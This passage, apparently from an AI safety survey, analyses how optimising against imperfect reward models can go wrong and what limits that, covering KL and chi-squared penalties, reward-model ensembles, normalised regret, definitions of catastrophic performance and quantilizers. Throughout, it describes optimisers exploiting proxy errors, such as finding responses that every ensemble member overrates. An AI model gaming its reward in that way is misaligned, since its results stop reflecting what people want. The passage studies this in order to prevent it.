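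The best reply is to choose a different limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that capping the probability ratio, much as a quantilizer does, still gives a positive true gain under heavy-tailed errors. In the example, a cap of 100 would keep the chance of an error above 1,000 to at most one in 10 million, so such errors would add at most about 0.00015 to the average score. The chi-squared penalty also works in this example, because the errors have a finite variance. If the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and a policy could again raise its score with almost no chi-squared divergence. The cap would still work, because it requires only a finite average error.

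Limiting the scores themselves is another option, but it can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Profits really are heavy-tailed, so the agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward were clipped.

### A few models in place of the full set

The guarantee also assumes that the trainer finds the worst reward function in the set. Two reward functions were enough for the cleaning robot, but only because the trainer searched the whole range of weights to find them. Suppose the trainer instead draws three weights at random between 0.2 and 0.8, and gets 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. The fast policy is best under all three, so it has no regret on the sample, although its regret at 0.2 is 6.

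A random sample of reward functions can give only a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the true reward function comes from the same distribution as N sampled functions, and the trainer fixed the policy before drawing them. The chance that the policy's true regret exceeds its regret under every sampled function is then at most 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 functions is equally likely to be the worst. This bound is 17% for five samples and 0.05% for 2,000.

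The statement is weaker in practice because the trainer uses the sample to choose the policy. Suppose each reward model has a 10% chance of overrating any given bad response, independently of the others. The chance that all five models in an ensemble overrate it is 1 in 100,000. A search through a million bad responses will then find about ten that every model overrates, and taking the minimum score won't reject them. With ten independent models, the expected number falls to 0.0001. An ensemble that withstands a weak optimiser may therefore be too small for a stronger one, and it protects even less if the models share errors.

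An imperfect search for the worst case weakens the guarantee more gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that their bound on regret over training environments worsens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the worst case, so the policy remains nearly as safe if the adversary always comes close. The trainer still needs to know how close the adversary comes, and in their harder mazes the adversary's regret estimates were badly wrong.

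Failing to find the best policy is less serious than failing to find the worst reward function. If the trainer can reliably work out a policy's worst case, the guarantee for that policy is valid even if a better policy exists. The trainer can then use any training method, check the resulting policy, and keep the reference policy if the check fails. Liu and colleagues' maximin policies would have failed this check because all of them had a negative worst-case gain. The check needs reliable estimates of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which are hard to get in large tasks.

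This favours rules that measure improvement over a reference policy, because a policy's smallest improvement is usually much easier to compute than its largest regret.

### How large a loss the guarantee allows

Even a valid guarantee may allow too large a loss. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, not whether it leaves people worse off than before. Fluri and colleagues normalise regret by dividing it by the gap between the best and worst possible values. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the worst is worth −900, and life without the AI system is worth 10. A policy worth 0 then has a normalised regret of only 10%, even though people lose all the value they had without the system.

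Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale that makes this visible. It runs between two reference values:

- Baseline value is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent.
- Orthogonal value is the expected reward of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. Formally, it is the one with the simplest distribution, meaning the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe.

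Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. If a Minecraft player spent years building a city, replacing it with randomly placed blocks would undo that work and reduce the value to roughly the orthogonal value. The worst possible outcome, such as a city designed to frighten the player, would have an even lower value. In the team's small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a policy worth 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

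The paper gives a definition but no theorem about how maximisers or cautious choosers behave. The definition can still help a trainer compare the rules. For example, minimax regret accepts a new policy whose effect could be between −9 and 11. If the orthogonal value is 8 below the baseline, this policy could undo all the benefits of the current state. A baseline-relative rule would reject the policy if the rule's reference were the option of not deploying the agent. In RLHF, however, the reference policy is itself an AI system, and deploying it could already be worse than the baseline.

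Marklund and colleagues also average performance over the designer's uncertainty, so a policy with a small chance of disaster may not count as catastrophic. Requiring improvement under every reward function in the set is stricter.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers do prove a theorem about catastrophe, using an earlier definition of it. They put a number on the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if an agent that fully maximises it is to stay above a safety threshold V:

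bits of information ≥ D / a.

Here a is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, where the outcome is the one easiest to reach on average. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, the first with probability V of heads and the second with a probability slightly above the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward function.

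If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, and so at least 4 billion comparisons, since each conveys at most one bit. The number is so large because any single safe outcome the designer describes will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to rank a huge number of alternatives correctly.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

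- The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so feedback about one outcome provides no information about another.
- Which outcomes are attainable provides no information about the true reward.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy without restraint.

The independence assumption is the least realistic, because reward models work by generalising between outcomes. The researchers also prove a version of the result in which outcomes fall into known groups and those in the same group have the same reward. They argue that this grouping changes little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That may be true in some tasks, but it doesn't establish the result for real reward models, which generalise in richer ways.

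The theorem covers some cautious methods. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble for each outcome, or subtracting a variance penalty, produces another fixed proxy, so the theorem applies if an agent maximises it without restraint. The theorem doesn't apply to maximin or minimax regret over whole policies, because the reward functions that decide the choice depend on which policies the environment makes available. It also doesn't apply to a rule that can fall back on a harmless reference policy. In the team's model, simple or random behaviour is harmless.

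Their proof that a limited agent can still improve on today's results uses a KL penalty to keep the agent close to such harmless policies. The proof requires those policies to differ in true value, and it doesn't show how large the improvement is or how to find the right penalty strength.

Cross and colleagues conclude, without assuming independent rewards, that a maximiser can cause disaster even when its values rarely disagree with people's, which is all that training guarantees in their model. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three can still value the crash most. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and disagreement about one is enough for disaster. If people consider some states perfect, a disastrous proxy must also be wrong about all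 of those, so training can tolerate more disagreement.

Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for continuous worlds. No matter how rarely a proxy is allowed to differ from people's values by more than a small tolerance, some permitted proxy has a narrow spike at the worst state. Any optimiser powerful enough to concentrate on that proxy's highest values will end up there. The theorem proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues consider their example unnatural and expect most natural proxies to do better. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy.

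The result covers agents that concentrate on the maximum, and Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as an alternative. The same guarantee about disagreement is useful to a quantilizer. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is wrong by more than α on at most a fraction δ of states. Because of its cap on probability ratios, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q lands on a badly misjudged state with a probability of at most δ/q. Its average true value is therefore at least

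average proxy value − α − δ/q.

With α = 0.01, δ = 0.1% and q = 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.11, even if the proxy has a spike at the worst state. Shrinking q to 0.1% removes the guarantee.

This bound holds only if the trainer measures disagreement over the same distribution the quantilizer samples from. If the trainer measured it over random states of the world, the quantilizer would have to choose among random states, and even the best 1% of those might be close to the orthogonal value. Sampling from the outcomes of a trusted policy avoids this, but the trainer then has to know how often the proxy is badly wrong about those outcomes.
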